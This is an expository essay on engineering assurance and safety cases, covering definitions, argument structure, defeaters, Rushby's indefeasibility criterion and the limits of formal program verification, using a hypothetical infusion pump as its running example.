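# Assurance as Justified Confidence: What It Means, Why It Rests on Judgement, and How It Differs from Proof

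## What assurance means and how an assurance case is built

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or security. Engineers want it before anyone relies on the system, because otherwise they might learn that a reactor, for example, is unsafe only after an accident. They usually set out their reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system has the property, together with the argument's evidence and assumptions. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

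*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and gas, and defence industries all use them now, but they do not all mean the same thing by "assurance", and the differences are large enough to cause problems.

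### Grounds, confidence or activity

ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". This second edition, published in December 2025, keeps the wording of the 2019 edition. Under this definition, assurance is the recorded material that gives readers confidence in a claim: test reports, analyses, and the reasoning that connects them to the claim.

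Computer security uses a similar definition. Common Criteria (2022) is the rulebook that a group of governments maintains for evaluating the security of IT products. It defines assurance as "grounds for confidence that a target of evaluation", meaning the product under examination, meets its security functional requirements. This omits ISO's word "justified", which probably matters little because grounds for confidence already imply some justification. The more important difference is that ISO's definition covers any claim, and its commentary includes both whether a specification meets real-world needs and whether the finished system meets the specification. Because the Common Criteria definition covers only the listed requirements, a product could have plenty of assurance in that sense even if its requirements omit the one attack its buyer should worry about.

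Hawkins and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, use "assurance" to mean the confidence itself, defining the assurance of a claim as "justifiable confidence in that claim". "Justifiable" is slightly weaker than "justified", since confidence might be justifiable on evidence that nobody has yet put together. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) begins its entry for *System Assurance* with "the justified confidence that the system functions as intended". But for "assurance" alone, NIST lists both the confidence and the grounds for it. An older definition from the US Committee on National Security Systems calls it a "measure of confidence", while the committee's 2015 glossary has "grounds for confidence". NIST lists one of its own publications, SP 800-39, as a source for both senses.

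In aviation, "assurance" often refers to work. *AC 20-174*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the term "development assurance process" and calls for applicants to propose development assurance levels for an aircraft's functions and components, together with the processes and objectives they will use to show compliance. Quality managers use the word in the same way. NIST's *Quality Assurance (Qa)* defines its subject as "planned and systematic activities" that provide adequate confidence. A 2010 NATO definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, instead defines assurance as the confidence that "system assurance activities" produce.

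Readers can mistake one sense of "assurance" for another. If a supplier reports that some software has a high level of development assurance, the report describes what the developers did, but a customer may read it as a statement about how much confidence is justified. Below, assurance means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. Its grounds are the evidence and reasoning behind it, and assurance activity is the work that produces them.

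All of these definitions also depend on distinguishing the state of a system from what someone believes about it. A hospital infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a patient's vein, can be safe even if nobody has ever examined it. A nurse can believe that it is safe because it looks new. An engineer who has studied good tests may be entitled to believe that it is safe and still be wrong, because of a defect that no reasonable test would have caught. A stricter standard, indefeasibility, would require that no credible new information could overturn the justification. Better design changes whether the pump is safe, and a good sales pitch changes whether people think so, but assurance concerns whether they are entitled to think so. ISO adds that reducing uncertainty about a property can be worth its cost even when the best estimate does not change. A study that does this would not make the pump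 safer, but it would give the hospital a better reason to buy it.

### A small case: the pump that must stop for air

Suppose the maker of a hypothetical infusion pump wants to show that it stops within one second of detecting air in the line, because air that enters a vein can block a blood vessel. The top claim is a statement that the pump has a property. ISO expects such a statement to be true or false and to include its limits: the permitted values, the conditions, the period for which it holds and the uncertainty it allows. The full claim might be that, in routine hospital use and throughout its service life, a pump of this model stops the flow no more than one second after its air sensor registers a bubble. A pump with a dead sensor would satisfy this claim because it would never detect anything, so a full safety case would need a separate claim about how reliably the sensor detects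 air.

The maker supports the top claim with three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor's signal reaches the controller within 0.2 seconds of detection | Bench tests with bubbles injected into the line |
| The controller sends a stop command within 0.3 seconds of receiving the signal | A mathematical proof about a model of the controller and its software |
| The motor stops the flow within 0.4 seconds of the command | Timed stops on ten pumps from the production line |

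The evidence is the material in the right-hand column. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the subclaims and then to the top claim. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, reports from his own reviewing that developers often neglect the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it bears on safety. In his view, a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case.

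The steps in the pump argument differ in strength. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Logicians call such an argument valid, and sound if its premises are also true. In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. New information can weaken such an argument even if every premise remains true. The step from the three subclaims to the top claim is deductive, since 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.9 seconds. The step from ten pumps to every pump of the model is inductive.

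Hawkins says that safety arguments are mostly inductive, which is hard to reconcile with the new ISO text. The 2019 edition, as quoted in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), required an artefact that "supports the contention" that the top claim holds. The 2025 edition requires a "convincing and sound" argument, and its notes define soundness as logicians do, as valid reasoning from true premises. Read literally, this definition means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case, and its readers may have no way to tell. One can make an inductive step valid by adding a premise that fills the gap, such as "if these ten pumps stop in time, all pumps of the model do". But then all the doubt is about the added premise, and someone still has to judge whether to accept it.

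That added premise is a warrant, the reason why the evidence or subclaims offered are enough to support a claim. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out a scheme for everyday, non-deductive argument in the 1950s. Hawkins regards it as the foundation of every notation that safety engineers use. It has six elements, and the third subclaim can supply all of them:

- **Data:** the timed stops on ten pumps.
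- **Claim:** every pump of the model stops the flow within 0.4 seconds of the command.
- **Warrant:** the ten pumps are typical of the rest.
- **Backing**, which supports the warrant: factory records showing that all the pumps have the same parts and tolerances.
- **Qualifier**, which marks the strength of the conclusion: "almost certainly".
- **Rebuttal**, an exception under which the claim might fail: "unless the motor's brake is worn".

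Toulmin's scheme covers a single step of an argument, but a whole case also needs a context, the setting in which its claims are supposed to hold. Kelly thinks it is impossible to argue that something is safe without a context, and suggests trying to do so for a house brick. For the pump, the context would include the model, the software version and a definition of routine use.

An assumption is something that an argument relies on but doesn't support. Careful writers state their assumptions so that others can check them, but the maker of the pump case left out the assumption that the controller's processor always runs at full speed. If the processor drops to half speed to save power when the battery is low, the 0.3 seconds become 0.6, the total becomes 1.2, and the top claim is false. The proof is still correct, because it was about a model with a full-speed processor.

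Someone who discovers the low-battery mode has found a defeater, a doubt or fact that, if accepted, would make belief in the claim unjustified. This one is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between the proof and the second subclaim. Even a reviewer who never did the sum would have to stop relying on that link. A hospital log showing that a pump took 1.4 seconds to stop would be a rebutting defeater, because it directly supports the opposite conclusion. SCSC notes that some writers add "undermining" defeaters for doubts about the evidence itself, such as a badly calibrated timer in the motor tests.

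A defeater can itself be defeated. If the maker shows that the pump will not deliver fluid on a low battery, the objection no longer holds, and the case is better because it now states a condition it had only assumed. Critics of safety cases, of whom the safety researcher Nancy Leveson is probably the best known, complain that people who set out to show that a system is safe collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Hawkins responds with a method in which the writer looks for challenges to each level of the argument before going on to the next.

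Hawkins's own example, an insulin pump, starts higher up, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Below it is one claim for each hazard in the maker's log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Such an argument can be no better than its list of hazards. Hawkins also separates the risk argument, in which every item must have a place in the causal chain leading to a hazard, from confidence arguments about whether to trust those items. In the air-detection case, the speed of the motor belongs in the risk argument and the calibration of the timer in a confidence argument. Mixing the two, he says, produces sprawling documents in which readers lose sight of the risk.

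Engineers commonly draw such arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows claims as "goals" and uses "strategies" to break them into smaller goals, until each rests on a piece of evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side. Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name and puts an argument between each claim and whatever supports it.

### What certifiers do with a case

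Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for its use. ISO observes that the authority is often the buyer when one company buys from another, and may be a government body or its agent in regulated fields. A regulator reviewing the pump case would ask whether the evidence is trustworthy, whether the warrants hold and whether anyone has looked for defeaters. It might then approve the pump for mains power only. SCSC wants the case to support the certification decision by listing its deficiencies and the limits of its validity. It also wants operators to keep the case up to date for later decisions about changing or retiring the system.

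Readers can easily infer too much from the resulting certificate. Common Criteria warns that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties examined and the methods used. Its criteria do not cover the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. It also treats the decision to put a product into operation as a separate step, with the evaluation as only one input.

The kind of rule determines how much of the argument a certifier sees. A prescriptive rule specifies what developers must build or which process they must follow, such as a construction code or a set of reviews and tests. A goal-based rule sets the result, for instance that each risk be as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves developers to argue that their system achieves it. Kelly describes a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive to goal-based regulation after Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. In both cases safety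 standards had existed, but designers and operators had not shown that they had thought safety through. Under goal-based regulation, operators have to argue that their systems are safe rather than just point to compliance.

According to Kelly, a prescriptive rule also rests on an argument, made in advance by a third party, that meeting its requirements achieves some degree of safety. That argument can be left implicit, as it is in DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance document for airborne software. DO-178C sets objectives for developing the software and aims at "a level of confidence in safety" that complies with airworthiness rules. It contains no explicit assurance case, so NASA researchers had to reconstruct one in a report for the FAA. According to *What is DO-178C?* by AdaCore, a company that sells tools for such software, the committee behind the document discussed requiring safety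 case analyses but decided on minimal changes because the previous edition had worked well in practice.

That record is a fair reason to leave a rule unchanged as long as the systems it covers stay much the same. When the technology changes, people need to know why the required steps used to be enough, and a list of steps does not include that reasoning. Goal-based rules make the reasoning explicit but rely on each developer to reason well. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both those who trust compliance alone, although there is no consensus on the standards, and those who build a case while ignoring the experience that the standards contain. He favours using both. The pump example shows why, since a prescribed checklist would catch the low-battery problem only if its writers had thought of power-saving modes, and a maker arguing freely from a goal could miss it just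 as easily.

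## When a belief in safety is justified: the philosophical analysis

A certifier reading the pump case has to decide whether its evidence justifies believing that the pump will stop in time. This question is closely related to the philosophical problem of what it takes to know something. The traditional answer, which goes back to Plato, is that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone knows that it is two o'clock if she believes it, she has good reason to believe it, and it is two o'clock.

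Few philosophers now accept this answer as it stands. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases in which a person has a justified true belief but does not seem to have knowledge, and other philosophers have been inventing "Gettier cases" ever since. One of the simplest comes from Bertrand Russell and predates Gettier's paper. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she had walked past at three, she would have believed just as firmly that it was two.

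In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, retells the story for engineers. In his reading, Alice has bad luck because the clock has stopped, then good luck because she happens to look when it shows the right time. He expects people who work in assurance to blame her justification. If her reasons were an assurance case, a reviewer would criticise it for never considering that the clock might be faulty.

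The pump's maker could be in Alice's position. Suppose the timer in the motor tests has jammed at 0.38 seconds, which happens to be how long the motors take to stop. The maker then has a true belief and ten recorded measurements to support it. But the timer would also show 0.38 for a motor with a worn brake, so the maker would ship a bad batch with the same confidence. A belief that is true only by luck is worth little in assurance, because engineers need evidence that would have revealed the problem if the claim were false.

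### Rushby's argument for indefeasibility

Russell's student Frank Ramsey proposed strengthening the justification by requiring it to use a reliable process. Rushby objects that this moves the problem to defining "reliable process". He prefers a criterion from later philosophers, including Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969), that the justification must have no defeaters. Alice's belief fails this test because she would no longer be justified in holding it if she learned that the clock had stopped.

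Lehrer and Paxson's case of Tom Grabit shows why this is too simple. We see someone who looks just like Tom stealing a library book, and we believe that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother, who has dementia, says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. There is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Her statement is a defeater, since hearing it would undermine our belief, yet it seems wrong that a confused remark we never heard should deprive us of knowledge. Counting a defeater only if nothing defeats it in turn leads to a regress with no obvious end, because some further fact might cast doubt on the dementia, and another fact on that one.

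Rushby departs from the philosophers by dropping truth from the standard and keeping justification. He argues that only an omniscient being knows which beliefs are true, and that the best humans can manage is a well-justified belief. Much of the ingenuity in Gettier cases goes into poorly justified beliefs that turn out to be true, which are of no interest in assurance. In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, he calls this standard "a criterion for justification, not knowledge" and treats false new information, such as the mother's story, as a quibble. An engineer who hears such a story can investigate it, and once she has shown it to be false, the original belief stands.

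Rushby's standard is that no new information would make us retract our belief in the case or, "more realistically", that we cannot imagine any such information. Whether it exists is a fact about the world, and may be as hard to discover as the truth that Rushby has just given up on. Reviewers can find out whether they can imagine any, but the answer depends on who the reviewers are. The pump's low-battery mode, which halves the processor's speed, made belief in the pump defeasible from the start under the strict version, but under the realistic one the maker was justified until somebody thought of power-saving modes. This is probably why Rushby emphasizes having several reviewers with different points of view, who search for defeaters by asking "what if this happens?"

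Indefeasibility is also why Rushby requires every reasoning step to be deductive. Subclaims that merely suggest the claim above them leave room for a defeater. With deductive reasoning, all the uncertainty lies in the steps from evidence to the lowest claims. Evidence cannot prove those claims, but its weight must pass a threshold, and skilled people will generally judge whether it does without calculation. Rushby calls a case sound if its reasoning is valid, its evidence passes the thresholds and it has no defeaters. This is easier to apply than the logicians' sense of "sound" that ISO adopted in 2025, because the premises have to be credible rather than certainly true.

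Rushby insists that making a step deductive by adding a premise, as anyone can do with the ten pumps, is not a trick. For example, someone might argue that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every hazard on their list. Rushby would add the premise that the list is complete, then ask for evidence about the method of hazard analysis, the care the analysts took and how well the method has worked before. Someone who leaves the step inductive never has to say how big the gap is, whereas someone who makes it deductive declares, in Rushby's words, "this is where we make our stand".

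Some philosophers of science would reply that even the laws of physics need an open-ended list of exceptions. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. Rushby grants that nobody can be sure of having listed every exception. He treats the completeness of this list, like that of the list of hazards, as a claim to argue for with evidence, so reviewers can see where the doubt is, though not how large it is.

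Rushby also distinguishes two kinds of weakness in evidence. Ten pumps are a small sample, but the maker can gradually reduce that weakness by timing more of them. Rushby calls this graduated defeat. A jammed timer would make a thousand measurements as worthless as ten, which he calls noetic defeat. He wants engineers to eliminate noetic defeat but only to manage graduated defeat.

### Cost, unknown unknowns and invented doubts

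Searching for every defeater could take a lot of work, since reviewers will spend time on many doubts that prove unfounded. Rushby replies that they can dismiss such doubts quickly if the case is indefeasible, because its writers will already have recorded the reasons. That is plausible for a finished case, but it doesn't address how much work it takes to finish one. *Assurance 2.0*, the framework Rushby later developed with Robin Bloomfield, has the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to advanced AI systems, and treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It then proposes a way to rank defeaters so that the team can start with the most significant.

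A harder objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby answers that engineers can at least build their arguments systematically. They can list all the components of a system and state the conditions under which claims about the parts justify a claim about the whole. These conditions often aren't met, and an aeroplane with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings can still be unsafe. Where no definitive list exists, as with hazards, engineers can offer evidence about how they searched. Rushby also thinks the criterion's strictness is valuable because it makes developers argue that they have thought of everything.

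As Rushby recognises, this reply works much better for some systems than for others, because it requires people to know and list all the possibilities. Designers of commercial aircraft can make this feasible by choosing conservative designs. Designers of self-driving cars can't produce such a list, because the cars meet unpredictable road users and may contain machine-learned software whose workings are opaque. Rushby suggests gathering and evaluating some of the evidence while such systems are running, but in 2020 he described that as a topic for future research.

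A hostile reviewer could also keep inventing objections, and nervous developers could pad their case in anticipation. The software that supports *Assurance 2.0* makes such objections easy to raise. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows a reviewer to attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of an argument. The top claim then counts as unsupported until someone deals with the doubt.

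Rushby answers that managers should screen proposed defeaters for relevance, and that a good record of past answers makes nuisance objections easier to reject as the case nears completion. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a refutation must add something new. Answering "the pump is too slow" with "it is false that the pump is too slow" only repeats the original claim. These rules are sensible, but the screening is a weak point, because a manager with a deadline might well have dismissed the low-battery mode as a nuisance.

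### Reliable processes and the removal of doubt

Ramsey's proposal resembles process-based engineering standards such as DO-178C, under which confidence in software comes largely from how it was developed. Rushby counts 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical class of aircraft software, and 26 for Level D. He reports that, by 2020, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure condition attributed to software assured to Level A. Someone who accepts Ramsey's view could reasonably say that this record justifies trust in the next Level A program. For highly critical systems, Rushby recommends basing assurance cases on existing guidelines, and he suggests historical experience as evidence for how much confidence a case deserves.

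But a process is reliable only at particular tasks. A good record of producing software that meets its requirements is no reason to trust the requirements themselves. Rushby notes that the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 Max crashes met its requirements, as far as anyone knew, and that the requirements were at fault.

Eliminative induction seeks to establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Francis Bacon proposed the method in 1620, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later developed it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply it to assurance in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). If someone has identified *n* defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) and eliminated *i* of them, the claim's "Baconian probability" is *i*/*n*.

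One example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks, which raises confidence from 0/4 to 3/4. Three doubts about the test remain: the judgement that it succeeded might be wrong, the results might belong to another version, or the record of which blocks ran might be mistaken. A short proof eliminates a final doubt, about whether the inference from the test to the claim is valid. Confidence is then 4/8, because four of the eight doubts have been eliminated.

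4/8 means that four of the eight identified doubts remain, so one can't reduce it to 1/2. It also doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true. If one block in a thousand contains an egregious error, the chance that this program has none is 99.6% before anyone tests it, and the test raises that only to 99.9%. Goodenough and colleagues think counting doubts gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence. They have a point, because the 99.6% comes from experience with other code, before anyone has looked at this program.

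The count has serious limits, most of which its proposers acknowledge. No one ever knows all the defeaters. The fraction also depends on how we divide up the doubts: for the same program, the same test gives 3/4 if we count blocks but 1/2 if we count the two possible paths. All defeaters count equally, even if some are much more likely than others. Once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt, another 15,000 don't change the fraction. A developer could also improve the fraction by listing a dozen trivial doubts and eliminating them all.

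The method has nevertheless developed into a style of assurance case called eliminative argumentation (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023, *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*). Its users try to refute "the system is unsafe" instead of supporting "the system is safe". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a successful application to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

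To compare the accounts on the pump, suppose the maker's process has produced thirty earlier models, none of which stopped late. Suppose also that reviewers listed ten doubts and the maker eliminated them all, but nobody considered the battery. Each row below starts from these assumptions, and in the last two rows the pump has no low-battery mode.

| What happens | Reliable process | Eliminative induction | Indefeasibility |
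|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the low-battery mode | Belief justified by the record | 10/10 | Strictly unjustified, though reviewers who cannot imagine a slow processor would accept it |
| An engineer discovers the mode | Still justified, if only the record counts | 10/11 | Unjustified until the maker changes the pump or the claim |
| A hospital logs a stop of 1.4 seconds, but its clock was wrong | Justified throughout | 10/11, then 11/11 after an investigation | In doubt, then justified again |
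| The maker times 1,000 more pumps and all stop in time | No change | No change | Still justified, with weightier evidence |

The accounts differ most clearly over the engineer's discovery. A regulator who checks only whether the developer followed the process has no reason to withdraw approval, even though the top claim is false. The Baconian count falls only from 10/10 to 10/11, which makes the battery problem look minor. Goodenough and colleagues would be stricter in practice. They say that when a system fails at low temperatures, developers can either fix it or narrow the claim to exclude those temperatures. The pump's maker would face the same choice.

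Indefeasibility is the only criterion that a single fact can change from met to unmet, which is what a safety decision seems to need. The drawback is that a mistaken hospital log can also put the case in doubt until someone checks the clock. That is acceptable for a pump, but it would be much less so for a system that produced thousands of false alarms a day.

### How Assurance 2.0 orders its checks

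Bloomfield, a safety engineer at City St George's, University of London, and Rushby made indefeasibility the centre of their framework. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge that some doubts will always remain. They consider a case indefeasible if its developers know about these doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. A case loses that status if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, which brings back the problem of unknown unknowns. Their later two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), requires that "no credible new information would change the judgement", so somebody still has to decide what is credible.

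Logical soundness takes priority over the framework's other checks. Developers may use only five kinds of argument step, and software can check that the steps connect, that they lead to a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that the developers have accepted. Software cannot check whether each step is sound, so people have to read its written justification and decide whether the claim follows.

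Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what a piece of evidence measures and what it is useful to conclude from it. They give the example of the US Army Air Force deciding where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. It had figures only for planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes. The measurements were correct, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from them that the fuselage most needed armour.

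Developers can add a numerical estimate of confidence only after they have found a case to be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that many methods of calculating confidence give odd results because they are meant to establish soundness at the same time.

The next step is to search for defeaters. If a defeater is true, the developers have to revise the argument and possibly the system. If they refute it, they can leave it in the case as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer. They can also accept a doubt as residual, provided the flaw is insignificant.

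The last check is on the risk from these residual doubts. The developers have to eliminate or mitigate any doubt that is significant by itself. They also have to count minor doubts, because these can add up. For example, ten questions about a program that an automated tool leaves for human review might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. Doubts that pose little risk even in large numbers, such as warnings about programming style, are negligible.

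This order reflects importance more than timing. Developers may look for support and defeaters at the same time, and may have to revisit the logic if they find a defeater late. By the end, they should have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, and judged the argument indefeasibly sound. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also use indefeasibility to decide when to stop work on a case, which they could not decide from a Baconian fraction or a process's good record.

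### Whether the decision maker understands

The official who approves the pump could receive a case that passes all these checks and still barely understand how the pump works. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) warns that this danger is growing as developers face pressure to move faster and AI tools produce assurance documents that look coherent. It generalises a principle from UK nuclear regulation: decision makers should understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them. People are also bad at noticing when they lack this understanding. In what psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth", they think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

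This goes beyond justified belief. A hospital manager may be justified in believing a competent engineer who says that the pump is safe. But if that is all she knows, she won't realise that the assurance may no longer hold when the hospital buys a different battery.

Bloomfield takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's 2017 book *True Enough*. Elgin thinks understanding a topic means grasping it, which includes knowing how to use what one has learned. A regulator who can recite the pump's three time limits knows some facts, and if she can also work out how a slower processor would change the total, she has begun to understand the pump.

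Elgin holds that understanding often depends on "felicitous falsehoods", models and simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose. They help by leaving out details. For example, the proof about the pump's controller might treat the processor's speed as constant. A real processor's speed varies slightly, but ignoring the variation makes it easy to see how the delay depends on the amount of work the software has to do.

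*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a deliberate inaccuracy from a useful assumption, which people accept for the sake of reasoning whether or not it is true. "The hospital keeps the pump plugged in" would be a useful assumption. "The pump runs at constant speed" is a deliberate inaccuracy, which is true enough on mains power but hides the change in speed that matters when the battery is low.

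Bloomfield fits felicitous falsehoods into *Assurance 2.0* by placing them in the models and justifying their use with separate claims. This keeps them out of the claims that support the top claim, all of which are supposed to be true. For example, the maker might use a model in which the processor's speed never varies, and claim separately that, on mains power, the variation adds less than a thousandth of a second. That claim could be true, and reviewers could look for defeaters to it.

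Elgin also expects the parts of an account to support one another. The parts of a conspiracy theory can do that too, so an account must also be tethered to fact, for example by a good sample. A fabric swatch can show customers a colour because it has that colour. Likewise, ten pumps from the production line can represent the product because they have the same brake. Measurements of ten hand-built prototypes with a better brake would be accurate, but they would not describe the product. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions for detecting coherence achieved by leaving things out, such as whether the case is coherent only because its writers narrowed the boundary of the system. That question would expose a pump case that excluded the battery.

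Bloomfield worries that this emphasis on coherence may lead people to resist anything new. He draws on Hannah Arendt's warning that our first impulse, when faced with something unprecedented, is to force it into old categories. He suggests defeaters to counter that impulse, but says the tension between coherence and novelty needs more work.

Barrett and colleagues ask the decision maker for a Personal Understanding Statement so that others can assess her understanding. In it she claims that she understands the case well enough to make the decision, and shows that she can explain it, reason about it, predict how changed conditions would affect it, challenge it and say how to revise it. She does not have to follow every detail. If she cannot check the proof about the controller, she may defer to someone who can, as long as she knows what the proof is for and can say why she trusts that person.

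She also lists what she does not understand and notes whether her decision depends on it. She might not need to follow the algebra in the proof, but she does need to notice that the proof assumes a full-speed processor. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on two AI scenarios but have not yet given the tests to decision makers, so it is still unclear how well the tests distinguish real understanding from the appearance of it.

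## What a proof establishes and what it leaves open: the logical analysis

An official who defers to an expert about the pump's proof still has to know what the expert has proved. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a formal specification, a description of required behaviour precise enough to calculate with. The proof also depends on assumptions. If *M* is the model, *A* the assumptions and *S* the specification, the theorem is that *M* and *A* together imply *S*. The theorem does not establish that *M* resembles the pump in the hospital, that *A* is true there, or that anyone should want *S*.

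### A failure that the pump's proof permits

The pump's controller has to send a stop command within 0.3 seconds of receiving the air signal. A formal version might be:

> For every time *t*, if the signal arrives at *t*, the controller sends a stop command at some time *u*, where *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 0.3.

In the model, the software repeats a single loop. On each pass it reads the sensor line, sends a stop command if the signal is on, and then updates the screen. A pass takes at most 1.5 million processor cycles, and the signal stays on until the software reads it. The proof assumes that the processor runs at 10 million cycles per second, so a pass takes at most 0.15 seconds. In the worst case, the signal arrives just after a reading. The software then reads it on the next pass, within 0.15 seconds, and sends the command within another 0.15 seconds. The total is at most 0.3 seconds, as the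 specification requires.

This short proof covers every moment at which a signal could arrive, not just the moments tried in a bench test. But it does not rule out the following failure. The pump detects a bubble, the controller sends the stop command in time, and the motor stops. The bubble is now past the sensor, so no new signal arrives, and after two seconds the software restarts the motor and the pump pushes the bubble into the patient. The proof is correct, and the controller has met its specification. The pump even satisfies the top claim of its safety case, because whoever wrote that claim also forgot to require that the flow stay stopped.

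The maker could add a requirement that the controller must not restart the motor until a nurse clears the alarm, and prove that the controller meets it, but someone would first have to notice that the requirement was missing. In general, assurance needs at least four claims that the theorem does not establish.

| Further claim | How it could be false of the pump | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
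| The specification captures what people want | The pump restarts with the bubble still in the line | Nurses and engineers working through what happens after a stop |
| The model matches the built system | The real signal lasts only while a bubble is in front of the sensor, so a small one can slip past between readings | Bench tests with very small bubbles |
| The assumptions hold in use | A low battery halves the processor's speed | Timing tests at every battery level |
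| The proof tool is sound | A bug lets the tool accept a step that does not follow | A second checker from a different team |

Proof can take over some of this work. If the maker built a larger model that included the tubing and tried to prove that no bubble reaches the vein, the attempt would fail and expose the restart. But the larger model would raise the same four questions about the tubing as well as the software. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, who helped create an early verification method called VDM, on the limits of this approach. Jones wrote that whether a specification does something useful is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

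### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about these gaps long before anyone had verified a large program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They based their main argument on how mathematicians come to believe theorems. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use it. People find mistakes this way, though it can take a while. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

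This process works badly for proofs that consist entirely of calculation. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The process works even worse for program verifications. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification. Nobody will read or correct it, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

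Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up better. Someone has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and this step is informal, however rigorous everything after it may be. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" therefore knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe it is, within what limits it works or what happens beyond them. De Millo and colleagues also feared that people who trusted the message would remove other protections. Their example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors in running programs because they expected programmers to verify everything they wrote in it.

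Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that the paper had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs, and that it was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since 1973. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied, in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later credited the paper with excellent observations but objected that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and a fantasy that only the most naive verifiers believed in, though he admitted that there had been quite a few such verifiers.

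The paper still divides people. Lipton (2019) took the title of *a polemical overreach* from a complaint by someone who wanted the paper left out of an anthology of classic papers. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports that the paper's points have survived, but the debaters were De Millo and Lipton, who agreed with each other. The paper's specific predictions have held up less well. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could point out that nobody had verified a working system. Verifiers have since proved that all the functions of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), are correct.

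The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) objected to verification on different grounds, arguing in *Program Verification* that the term relies on an ambiguity. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, whose behaviour no deduction can guarantee. He concluded that verification could not succeed, even in theory, as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

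Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, thinks a few lines are enough to refute the claim that program verification is impossible. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". For the pump, it could be "the controller sends a stop command or it does not". Every controller satisfies this, even one that has failed, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin is right that this is a proof about a real program on real hardware, but the hospital learns nothing from it about how the controller behaves. A proof of any useful specification needs a premise about how the hardware behaves, which people can support only by observation.

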